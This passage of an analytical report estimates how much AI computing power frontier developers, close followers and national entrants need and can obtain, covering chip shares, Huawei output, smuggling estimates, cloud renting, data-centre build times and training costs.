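The estimate combines customs records from around the world with figures for domestic production. Most AI chips cross at least one border between the factory and the data centre, and customs officers give each shipment a product code from a system that most countries share. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) track AI hardware with three of these codes, which cover servers, graphics cards and their parts. An analyst can add up a country's imports under such codes, subtract what it sends on, and convert the dollars into computing power by assuming which chips were inside. Each of those steps can go wrong:

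- Countries classify the same goods differently. In July 2025 the United States and Taiwan both reported about $13 billion of trade under three AI-related codes. The United States put most of it under one code, and Taiwan put more under each of the other two. Adding the codes together mostly solves this problem.
- Goods may cross a border several times before anyone uses them. *Trade in AI-Related Products* finds that Mexico and Taiwan account for about half of American trade in such goods, and that Mexico is important for both imports and exports. An analyst who forgets to subtract exports would count some hardware twice.
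- A border crossing doesn't reveal who designed a chip or who will use it. AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?* (2025) points out that South Korea, one of the largest chipmaking countries, buys more semiconductors from the United States than it sells there.
- Smugglers don't fill in forms honestly. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, as Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found.

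*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) instead listed individual data centres, and put the American share at about 75% and the Chinese share at about 15%. According to the Federal Reserve, the list covers only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity, and its Chinese figures are lower bounds. The two methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement on roughly three-quarters for the United States makes that figure more credible. China's share is much less certain and could easily be 15% rather than Epoch AI's 10%.

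These are also shares of where chips are, and a Chinese company can rent chips that sit in Malaysia.

### How many chips a frontier developer uses

OpenAI is the best-documented case because it disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) uses the power needs of each generation of Nvidia hardware to convert this capacity into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. An estimate based on OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing was broadly similar.

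By then chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, but data centres need time to install them. If that takes three months, about 16 million were running, and OpenAI's share was

*1.7 / 16 ≈ 11%*.

If it takes six months, only about 12 million were running and the share was 14%. The table uses the 16 million figure. The figures for Google and Meta are much less certain than the others because both also use their chips to rank posts and choose advertisements, and Google rents many to customers.

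| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Share of those running |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | just under 2 million | about 12% |
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 11% |
| Meta's frontier laboratory | about 1 million | about 7% |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | at least 6% |
| xAI | 0.6–0.7 million | 4% |

Epoch AI expected OpenAI and Anthropic to roughly quadruple their computing power in 2026 while the world's total tripled. On that forecast, OpenAI would end the year with about 6.8 million H100-equivalents, or 14% of the 48 million running worldwide.

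For a newcomer, xAI is the most useful comparison, since it has the smallest stock in the table and still topped Epoch AI's capabilities index in July 2025. If an entrant needs the same share, then at the end of 2026 it needs

*0.04 × 48 million ≈ 1.9 million*

H100-equivalents. That is about half a million of the chips that Nvidia is shipping this year, which average nearly four H100-equivalents each.

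Two million is a rough figure and may well be too high. It includes the chips used to answer customers' questions, and a newcomer needs fewer of these because it has fewer customers. Moonshot is stronger evidence that the figure is too high. Epoch AI estimates that all of China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, only slightly more than OpenAI, and many companies shared them. If half of them went to language models and six developers split that half equally, each would have had about 170,000, or 1% of the world's running total. Yet several Chinese companies were close followers, and Moonshot reached the frontier on public measures the next year.

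Some of them probably had far less than an equal share. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* describes a leaked transcript in which Liang Wenfeng reportedly told investors that DeepSeek had received about 16,000 Huawei chips, equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series. The Huawei chips amount to only about 10,000 H100-equivalents, though DeepSeek also has Nvidia chips.

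A share of 1% would be nearly 500,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, so a close follower probably needs between 100,000 and 500,000. The low end applies only if the follower can learn a lot from the leaders' models and published methods. Without that help, the requirement is probably closer to xAI's.

Both thresholds rise with the world's stock, which roughly triples each year, so an entrant whose chips will arrive in a year should order about three times what it would need today.

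### What Huawei can make

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that it will produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, against 5.9 million from Nvidia. Huawei's best current chip does about half as much arithmetic as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Adjusted for performance, Huawei's output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. The ends of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges most favorable to Huawei raise that figure only to 6%.

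Memory is the main limit on Huawei's output. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use HBM made in China. Another 750,000 use slower memory, so they are better suited to one stage of answering users' questions than to the rest. About 430,000 use either HBM that Huawei bought abroad and stockpiled before American export controls took effect or smuggled HBM, and the remaining 80,000 use smuggled HBM. The stockpile should run out this year. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei would make about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia through 2028, when its output would reach about a million H100-equivalents a year.

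An analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) reaches a similar result by a different method. It deliberately assumes that Huawei's production is very high, at two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even then, Huawei would make only 4% of Nvidia's total in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The analysis supports keeping export controls, but its assumptions favour Huawei.

Huawei's revenue forecast raises some doubt about the figure of 1.5 million chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* cites a Financial Times report that Huawei expects $12 billion from AI chips this year. That works out to $8,000 per chip, while Epoch AI assumes about $20,000 for Huawei's best model. Either most of the chips are much cheaper than that model, or the forecast counts only early orders, or Huawei will sell fewer chips than Epoch AI thinks.

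A Chinese developer needs only enough chips for one frontier model and its users, which is fewer than Nvidia sells, so comparing Huawei with Nvidia overstates the difficulty. If the frontier threshold of 1.9 million grows by 2.5 times a year, it will be about 12 million at the end of 2028. Huawei's entire output from 2026 to 2028 would probably be under three million, shared among all its customers. Chinese chips alone could therefore not keep even one developer at the frontier by xAI's standard, though they could support a few close followers.

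The outlook for entrants could improve somewhat around 2030. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, which is only 12% to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Epoch AI also doubts that the leading developers can keep quadrupling their computing power, because spending would soon have to more than double every year from about $1 trillion. If the leaders slow down late in the decade while Huawei's memory supply grows, 12 million H100-equivalents would bring an entrant much closer to them than the comparison with Nvidia suggests.

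These figures measure theoretical arithmetic capacity, so they overstate Huawei's position in one way and understate it in another. Huawei's software is far less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei chips but went back to Nvidia when it could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site. Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had used Huawei chips for part of its V4 model's training. Huawei compares better at serving models, which depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory. On that measure, Huawei's output using Chinese memory would be about 3% of Nvidia's in 2028 instead of 1%.

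### Smuggled and licensed chips

Chinese buyers also get American chips that the export rules forbid. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of the computing power in China and about as much as xAI had.

Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways. One starts from chips that indictments and journalists say left the legal supply chain. The two largest cases involve the server maker Supermicro, whose employees American prosecutors accuse of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, and Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. The alleged cases add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Some allegations may be wrong, some chips may never have reached China, and nobody has noticed some of the smuggling, so in simplified form

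*smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that reached China ÷ share detected*.

Epoch AI estimates that the share detected is between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25%. The result is eight times larger at one end of that range than at the other. This method gives a median of about 530,000.

The other method starts from the sellers inside China. Journalists found between 70 and 100 of them in 2024. Epoch AI multiplies a range for the number of sellers by a range for how many chips each sells in a year, from about 200 to 12,000, and adds an amount for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The result is about 700,000 chips.

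The agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because both rely on the same small body of investigative reporting and probably include some of the same chips. Epoch AI averages random draws from the two distributions, which narrows the final range. If the estimates share errors, the true range is wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Other estimates are lower, though not by much once they use the same units:

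| Source | Period | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 |
| Aqib Zakaria, ChinaTalk | through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | through 2025 | 466,000 chips, or 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million H100-equivalents |

Zakaria extended the CNAS figure into 2025, and Epoch AI borrowed CNAS's method for counting sellers, so these estimates are not independent either. Much of the remaining gap comes from Epoch AI's view that smugglers handled more of the newest chips. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) mentions more than 450,000 smuggled chips, counted as individual chips rather than H100-equivalents.

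Direct records support a much smaller number. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 diverted shipments, worth about $13.4 million, in trade data and at least 56 restricted chips in Chinese university purchases. It says these findings almost certainly understate the total, since it counted only chips that the documents name. The Malaysian trade gap is a better check. If the missing $3.2 billion of servers cost the same per unit of computing power as those in the Supermicro case, they held about 180,000 H100-equivalents. That figure covers only one route into China, so a total below Epoch AI's lower bound of 290,000 is hard to believe.

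Smuggling helps China more than it helps any single developer. One seller described orders of 200 to 300 chips, and a developer would struggle to assemble one large, uniform data centre from orders that small. Smuggled chips can also cost 1.5 to 2 times the maker's price, and repeated arrests make the supply unreliable.

The largest untapped supply of chips in 2026 was legal sales to China. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites records showing that American officials approved the sale of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, but there is no public count of how many arrived. In November 2026 about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). Beijing does not want its industry to rely on American technology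 and was withholding approval for large-scale imports. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so those chips hold nearly as much computing power as Epoch AI's middle estimate for all chips smuggled by the end of 2025. Several large Chinese internet companies had each received only about 10,000. China's shortage is thus partly its government's choice, and the government could reverse that choice much faster than it could build a memory factory.

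### What a buyer outside both countries faces

Suppose a government in Europe, Asia or the Gulf has the money and wants to buy chips legally. Together, all countries outside the United States and China had about 18% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, or about 3.6 million. A developer as large as xAI was then would have needed nearly a fifth of those.

A rich state can meet the price of chips more easily than it can improve its place in the queue. Manufacturers prefer customers with a long record and large, certain orders, and TSMC holds capacity for Apple even when others would pay more. When uncertainty about licences delayed sales of the H200 to China in March 2026, Nvidia moved the factory capacity to its next generation of chips, for which OpenAI and Google had firm orders. Many manufacturing contracts run for years, so a newcomer may find no capacity for sale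 at any price. Some of the largest buyers have offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines. A state could do the same, but it would wait years for the chips.

A buyer also needs the US government's goodwill, because American rules cover the leading chips wherever they go. In 2025 American officials asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country, and the Malaysian government set up a task force to tighten its rules (Fortune, 2025). Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia had reached $1.87 billion that March, up 366% in a year, and Tom's Hardware noted that the surge could mean either new data centres or chips on their way to China. An honest buyer in such a country has to prove that its chips are not going to China. Allies have an easier time, and CNAS wants the United States to export to them aggressively, but the chip shortage still works against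 them. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, licences to sell the H200 to China require evidence that the sales will not reduce supply for American customers, and the US government could apply the same condition elsewhere.

South Korea is probably the best-placed buyer, since its companies make most of the world's HBM. In October 2025 Nvidia announced that it would supply the country with more than 260,000 of its newest chips, equivalent to about 650,000 H100s. That matches xAI's stock at the end of 2025, but the plan divides the chips among the government and four companies over several years. Even if one developer had all of them by the end of 2026, it would have about a third of the frontier threshold, though more than a close follower needs.

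## Checking whether cloud and data centres can stand in for owned chips

A developer needs access to chips to reach the frontier, but it doesn't have to own them. OpenAI and Anthropic are both at the frontier, and they get almost all of their computing power from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI, and Anthropic rents mainly from Google and Amazon.

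Renting can also be much faster than building. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* records that xAI began work on that data centre, in Memphis, Tennessee, in April 2024 and had 276,000 H100-equivalents there by July 2025, 15 months later. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole site and expected to start using it within the month.

An entrant therefore needs a contract that guarantees it enough running chips through several generations of models. How hard such a contract is to get depends on who has chips to rent and what they want in return.

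### Renting from a few large landlords

Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter. The estimate covers chips from five makers and misses some owners, but the rise is probably too large to be explained by small gaps in the data.

Chinese companies owned another 5% or so, not counting smuggled chips or chips they rent abroad. That leaves about 24% for everyone else. If the shares stayed the same through 2026, these other owners would have about

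*0.24 × 48 million ≈ 11.5 million*

A developer that needs 1.9 million H100-equivalents to reach the frontier would have to rent a sixth of those running at the end of the year, and their owners or the leading developers already use many of them. An entrant renting at that scale will probably have to deal with a hyperscaler.

At the largest sites, one company often owns the chips and another uses them. The table uses Epoch AI's records and projections, which have different dates.

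| Site | Owner of the chips | Users | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1.1 million, June 2026 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 760,000, May 2026 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 690,000, March 2026 |
| Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 510,000, May 2026 |
| Fairwater, Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 370,000, February 2026 |
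| Nusajaya, Malaysia | None listed | None listed | 280,000, January 2026 |
| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | G42 (likely) | OpenAI | 250,000, expected December 2026 |

SpaceXAI is xAI under its new owner, the rocket company SpaceX. Cursor makes software for programmers.

Data-centre owners want long commitments. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, puts Anthropic's contract with SpaceXAI at $1.25 billion a month through 2029. If Anthropic paid that from June 2026, the total would be about $54 billion. Epoch AI notes that a year of these payments is more than Anthropic spent on all its computing power in 2025. Few start-ups could commit to that much, and a data-centre owner has little reason to accept such a commitment from a company that may fail before the contract ends.

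A common solution is for the cloud provider to buy a stake in the AI firm that rents its chips. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after a restructuring in October 2025, when OpenAI also agreed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. These investments reverse Teece's advice that innovators buy a stake in a scarce asset. The start-up gets chips and a supplier with a reason to keep providing them, but it gives up some of its future profits and perhaps some freedom to switch suppliers.

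Many cloud providers compete with the AI firms that rent from them. Google sells computing power to Anthropic and OpenAI while training Gemini, and Amazon supplies Anthropic while training its own models. Teece warned about suppliers that are also competitors, but so far the rivalry hasn't kept Anthropic or OpenAI from the frontier. Google allocates about half of its machine-learning computing power to its cloud business, although it is short of chips itself.

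This is weaker evidence for a newcomer, because OpenAI and Anthropic are large enough customers to make several suppliers compete for their business. OpenAI added Google in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026, and Anthropic signed expansions with Amazon and Google and a new contract with CoreWeave in a single month. A start-up that rents from one provider can't do that, and it may be the first to lose capacity when the provider runs short. Government rules on remote access could also stop a foreign developer from renting chips that it is already barred from buying.

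### What a large site needs

An entrant that can't rent enough computing power has to build a data centre or find a partner to build one. The chips are the most expensive part, but they can't be used without electricity, cooling and permits.

Electricity is usually the slowest of these. The largest AI sites now use roughly a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts), about the output of a typical nuclear power plant, and few grids have that much to spare in one place. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study, reports that connecting a new power source to the American grid took five years on average in 2023, up from under two in the early 2000s. Large transformers, which convert electricity between high and low voltages, take more than two years to arrive in North America. Developers in Britain have waited ten years or more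 to add power.

Many builders therefore generate electricity on site, usually with gas turbines, while they wait for the grid. This can save a year or more, but it costs more per unit of electricity and gets difficult at gigawatt scale. Turbines are also scarce, and the manufacturer GE Vernova says it has sold out through 2028.

Cooling involves a similar trade of money for time. At least six of the American sites in Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, will use closed loops that don't evaporate water. Epoch AI thinks this will probably save time but make the sites more expensive.

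Permits depend most on policy. The Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, got its first permit for gas turbines within two weeks of applying. The European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in its plan for large AI data centres in June 2025, but had not issued a formal call for proposals by the time of the Carnegie study a year later. Grid rules also matter. Texas lets power plants connect before all transmission upgrades are complete, and connects them in two to three years, compared with five to seven in most other states.

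### What a year of delay costs

Phillips-Robins and colleagues tried to estimate how much these delays cost. They call the time from project approval to the first running chips "time to power". Their model estimates the value of a 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries over a twelve-year life. It subtracts what the data centre spends from what it earns, and discounts later amounts because money is worth more the sooner it arrives. The estimate for a site in the United States is about $10 billion. The table shows how much different setbacks reduce a site's value.

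| Change to a 100-megawatt US site | Loss in value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | About $550 million |
| Doubling of electricity prices | $441 million |
| Loss of typical state tax breaks | $338 million |
| 20% tariff on servers, with buyers paying 60% of it | $172 million |
| Hot climate instead of a cool one | $60 million |

Electricity costs less than 5% of annual revenue in the model, so it matters less than many governments assume. Chips and other computing equipment make up about 80% of the initial cost, and their price is similar everywhere, so cheap land or labour has little effect.

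The result depends on several assumptions:

- Every site uses Nvidia's GB200 chips, earns $10 per chip-hour at first, and is busy 70% of the time. The rental price falls as chips age, and the owner replaces them every four years.
- Revenue is the same in every country. Cloud prices suggest this is roughly right, except in South Korea, where they are 23% higher.
- The owner is a hyperscaler that pays for the site from its own cash, with a cost of capital of 6% a year after inflation.
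- Half of the result comes from a version in which the site runs on gas turbines until the grid connection is ready, and half from a version in which it waits for the grid.
- After twelve years the site is worth eight times its average annual earnings before interest, tax and depreciation.

The 6% cost of capital explains most of the headline figure. If a delay simply pushes everything back by a year, the loss is

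*$10 billion × (1 − 1/1.06) ≈ $566 million*,

which is very close to the model's answer. A start-up whose investors expect 12% would lose nearly 11% of the value instead of 5.5%. The exact dollar figure is therefore less important than the ranking, and *Securing Full Stack U.S. Leadership in AI*, a 2025 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies that OpenAI helped to fund, also names speed of access to power as the critical factor in where companies invest.

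The timeline estimates are rougher than the financial ones. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate 22 months for the United Arab Emirates, 24 for the United States, 34 for Britain, 40 for South Korea and 42 for Germany. They started from real projects and adjusted by judgement. For the United States, Epoch AI's data gave averages of 13 months for sites with their own power and 25 for sites on the grid. They raised these to 18 and 30 because queues are growing and the data may over-represent unusually fast projects. They are less confident in their estimates for the other countries. The estimates also leave out early planning and land permits.

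The model measures profit, and an entrant has more to lose from delay than profit. A state could easily absorb a loss of $550 million, but the frontier moves while the state builds. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Suppose that an entrant plans a site as large as today's record and opens it after 24 months. If the trend continued, the record by then would be larger by a factor of

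*2^(24/7) ≈ 11*.

After Germany's 42 months, the largest site would be 64 times larger. The trend will probably slow, since Epoch AI's list of planned sites implies a doubling about every ten months through early 2028. That still gives factors of about 5 and 18. A developer doesn't need the largest site, because it can spread training over several, as Google does. But a country that builds slowly has to plan for a much larger site than it needs today, or rent abroad while it builds.

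South Korea is well placed to buy chips, but more than half of its grid upgrades have run late in recent years. If its chips arrive on schedule, electricity could become the limiting input.

### Colossus 2 and Horinger

xAI started two years after Anthropic and eight years after OpenAI, yet it built what was the world's largest AI data centre in 2026. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* reconstruct both from satellite images and company disclosures.

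| | Colossus 2 | Horinger |
|---|---|---|
| Land clearing began | February 2025 | October 2023 |
| First chips running | October 2025, after 8 months | June 2025, after 20 months |
| H100-equivalents | 1.11 million, June 2026 | 81,000, August 2026 |
| Power for computing | 946 megawatts | 170 megawatts |
| Estimated cost | $35.8 billion | $6.4 billion |
| Expected size | 1.82 million, early 2027 | 141,000, early 2028 |

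Horinger has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 and took twice as long to reach that level. Colossus 2 has 5.6 times as much electrical power, and its Nvidia chips do about 2.5 times as much arithmetic per megawatt as Huawei's. Together, these two differences account for the whole gap of nearly 14 times.

xAI was fast largely because it avoided waiting for the grid. It placed gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, which let them run for up to 12 months without a full permit, according to The Decoder's *Semianalysis says Colossus 2 puts xAI ahead of Meta and Anthropic*. It rented many of the turbines and bought batteries from Tesla, another of Elon Musk's companies. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, calculated that the site had about 200 megawatts of cooling after six months, which had taken Oracle, OpenAI and the builder Crusoe 15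 months. A late entrant with enough money, a cooperative state government and chips on order can therefore catch up in data centres within about 16 months.

It's less clear why Horinger has been slow, since China as a whole builds quickly. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count over 24 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds in China, against 56 gigawatts in the United States, and say that operators in China can build 100 megawatts in 12 months. China has over two-fifths as much data-centre power as the United States but perhaps a seventh as much AI computing power. A shortage of advanced chips explains that difference better than a shortage of buildings or electricity.

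A Chinese developer may also be able to get more computing power than Horinger offers. Huawei probably serves many customers there, and Alibaba's site at Zhangbei already had about 130,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026. In August the energy company Envision opened a campus in Ulanqab with a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts, and DeepSeek is reportedly planning a data centre there too, according to Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek's Ulanqab pivot taps China's energy strengths, natl plan* (2026). Planned power capacity is a poor guide to how many chips a site will hold, and Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, expect Horinger to stay far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028. All of Horinger's current chips together would fall just short of the 100,000 H100-equivalents that a close follower probably needs at a minimum.

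Colossus 2 also shows why a data centre shouldn't be treated as proof of a strong developer. xAI was last clearly measured at the frontier in July 2025, before the site opened. xAI has since rented all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic, a competitor. That may simply be good business, but a company confident it could use every chip to improve its own models would have less reason to rent them out.

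### Data centres in the Gulf

The Gulf states offer the best test of whether hosting data centres leads to a frontier developer, because they have money, energy and governments that can order utilities to give AI priority. In May 2025 the United States and the UAE announced a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, with a first phase of 1 gigawatt (U.S. Department of Commerce, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, 2025). At full size it could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand (Zanon, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, 2026). G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, leads the project.

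Workers began clearing land for the Abu Dhabi campus in June 2025, and Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, reported in December 2026 that the first two buildings, with 200 megawatts, were complete. Epoch AI, in *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, expects them to hold about 253,000 H100-equivalents. That would be enough for a local developer to be a close follower if it could use them all, but Epoch AI lists OpenAI as the user. For an entrant, controlling the use of chips matters more than owning them. A local company probably owns the chips in Abu Dhabi and an American one uses them, while an American developer in Indiana is at the frontier with chips it rents.

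Access to the chips also came with conditions. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, says that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres. Reported export agreements limit purchases for the site to 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. If those chips perform like the ones in Colossus 2, that is about 250,000 H100-equivalents, roughly what the first two buildings need. Epoch AI expects the site to have 2 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. Filling the rest of the site by then would take seven times the computing power of the first two buildings in about a year, so the United States would probably have to raise the limit even if newer chips are much better.

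War has added another risk. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Officials now plan to spread the later phases across the country and may put some buildings underground. In the Carnegie model, the UAE's sites are worth 3.5% more than American ones in peacetime. A six-month delay with higher building and insurance costs would make them worth 1.7% less than American sites, and a year's delay with still higher costs would make them worth 7.8% less.

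The Gulf's data centres have so far brought little local ability to train frontier models. The UAE's Falcon model dates from 2023, before the campus existed. In September 2025 a university in Abu Dhabi and G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on one of Alibaba's open-weight models. Saudi Arabia is at an earlier stage. Its state-backed company Humain plans more than 6 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, but the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah reported in September 2026 that Gulf projects depend on foreign partners such as OpenAI.

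It is too early to call this a failure, because the first large site has only just opened. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a host government can tax operators, require local partners and encourage them to share know-how, and that large data centres may attract researchers. They acknowledge that the host doesn't automatically control the models that others train there. Running a data centre teaches people useful skills in powering and cooling chips, but the tenant's staff decide how to train the model. Malaysia doesn't have a close follower either, though a single site there has had hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents since early 2026.

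The UAE also appears to want something other than its own rival to OpenAI. *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that G42's chief executive presents AI services as a possible export business. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that OpenAI has signed agreements with Abu Dhabi's government, state investors and energy companies, and that funds in the region are discussing investing in its next funding round. Owning shares in the leading developers and renting chips to them may be a better investment than competing with them.

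A Gulf state's data-centre capacity in gigawatts is therefore a poor sign that it will soon have its own frontier developer. A better sign would be a contract that reserves several hundred thousand H100-equivalents for a local developer for several years, with an American licence that allows the developer to train its own models on them.

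## Estimating the capital an entrant needs and can keep raising

A contract for several hundred thousand H100-equivalents costs billions of dollars a year, and computing power is only part of a developer's costs. Published figures range from the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for training one model to the $34 billion that OpenAI spent in 2025. Most of the difference comes from what the figures cover. DeepSeek's is for a single successful training run, while OpenAI's includes a year of experiments, failed runs, salaries, serving users and work on the next model.

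### The cost of one training run

The most careful early estimates come from Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*. They studied 41 models that were among the ten largest by training computation when released. Chips outlast a training run, so they counted only the value the hardware lost during each run, plus electricity. They assumed that better chips cut the value of old ones by about 28% a year. By this method, GPT-4's training run cost $40 million, and the cost of frontier runs had grown 2.4-fold each year since 2016. They projected that a run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

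An entrant that buys its chips must pay for them in full, even though one training run uses up only part of their value. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware behind GPT-4 cost $800 million to acquire, 20 times the cost of the run. The entrant needs all of that money before it has a model to sell, and it has to keep using the chips afterwards to justify the price. Renting spreads the cost over the years of the contract.

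The final run also uses a small part of the computing power that goes into a model. Cottier and colleagues assumed that total computing during development was 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, but company accounts have since pointed to a larger multiple. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies' spending on research computing with the estimated cost of the final runs behind their released models. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent in 2024, 12.3% of $216 million at Z.ai and 22.6% of $141 million at MiniMax, a Shanghai developer. Research computing therefore cost about 4 to 10 times as much as the final runs.

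These multiples are rough. The company totals include basic research and models that never came out, and Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the final runs from published details. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models.

Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing 2026) reports that less than a third of it went to serving customers. That leaves at least $6 billion for research. If a tenth of that paid for final runs, as at OpenAI in 2024, Anthropic spent about $600 million on them in six months. That sum covered several models, so Cottier and colleagues' figure of $1 billion for a single run still looks plausible for 2027.

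### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

DeepSeek published its figure in December 2024, in the technical report on its V3 model. The company trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, and assumed a rental price of $2 an hour. The run took 2.788 million chip-hours, so

*2.788 million × $2 ≈ $5.6 million*.

DeepSeek said the figure left out earlier research and experiments on the model's design, methods and data. It also left out salaries, and the rental price was hypothetical because DeepSeek used its own chips. If DeepSeek's final runs took the same share of research computing as those at the three companies above, the computing behind V3 cost about $25 million to $58 million. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, though DeepSeek shared them with Liang's hedge fund. The $294,000 that DeepSeek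 later gave for its R1 model covers only the further training that turned V3 into a reasoning model.

The $5.6 million is about a seventh of what Cottier and colleagues estimated for GPT-4, which finished training about two years earlier. The true difference is probably larger, because the $5.6 million is based on rental prices, which usually give a figure about twice as high as their method does. Matching a level of ability that somebody else has already reached gets much cheaper within a few years.

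Some of the saving comes from better chips and methods, and some may come from skipping ideas that the leaders tried and dropped. Denain and Wu reasoned that followers who do this should spend a larger share of their research computing on final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction and Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

DeepSeek's figure is good evidence that one more training run is cheap for a company that already has thousands of chips and an experienced team, but not that a newcomer could acquire both for a similar sum.

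### What a whole year costs

Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025* made OpenAI's audited 2025 accounts public, and the Financial Times verified them. The $34 billion in costs included $19.2 billion for research and development, $7.5 billion for the cost of revenue (mostly serving users), $5.7 billion for sales and marketing, and $1.6 billion for administration, according to ProPakistani's *OpenAI Suffered 8x More Losses in 2025* (2026). Research spending was $7.8 billion in 2024, and TechSpot reports that $10.6 billion of the 2025 total went to Microsoft.

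Epoch AI has broken down the spending of three other developers. The last column divides each company's revenue by everything it spent on computing.

| Company and period | Research computing | Serving users | Staff and other costs | Revenue | Revenue per dollar of computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | $2.9 billion | $4.5 billion | $0.66 |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | $134 million | $53 million | $0.29 |
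| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | $120 million | $27 million | $0.14 |

The Anthropic row relies on press reports from late 2025, and Z.ai's computing figure leaves out hardware the company owns. All three spent more on research computing than on anything else, and none earned enough to pay for its computing.

### A budget for a hypothetical entrant

Suppose that a new developer wants to be a close follower and keeps 200,000 H100-equivalents running all year, which is inside the range of 100,000 to 500,000 that a close follower probably needs at the end of 2026. Denain and Wu assume rental prices between $1.50 and $3.00 an hour for chips of this class. At $2, the computing bill is

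*200,000 × 8,760 hours × $2 ≈ $3.5 billion*.

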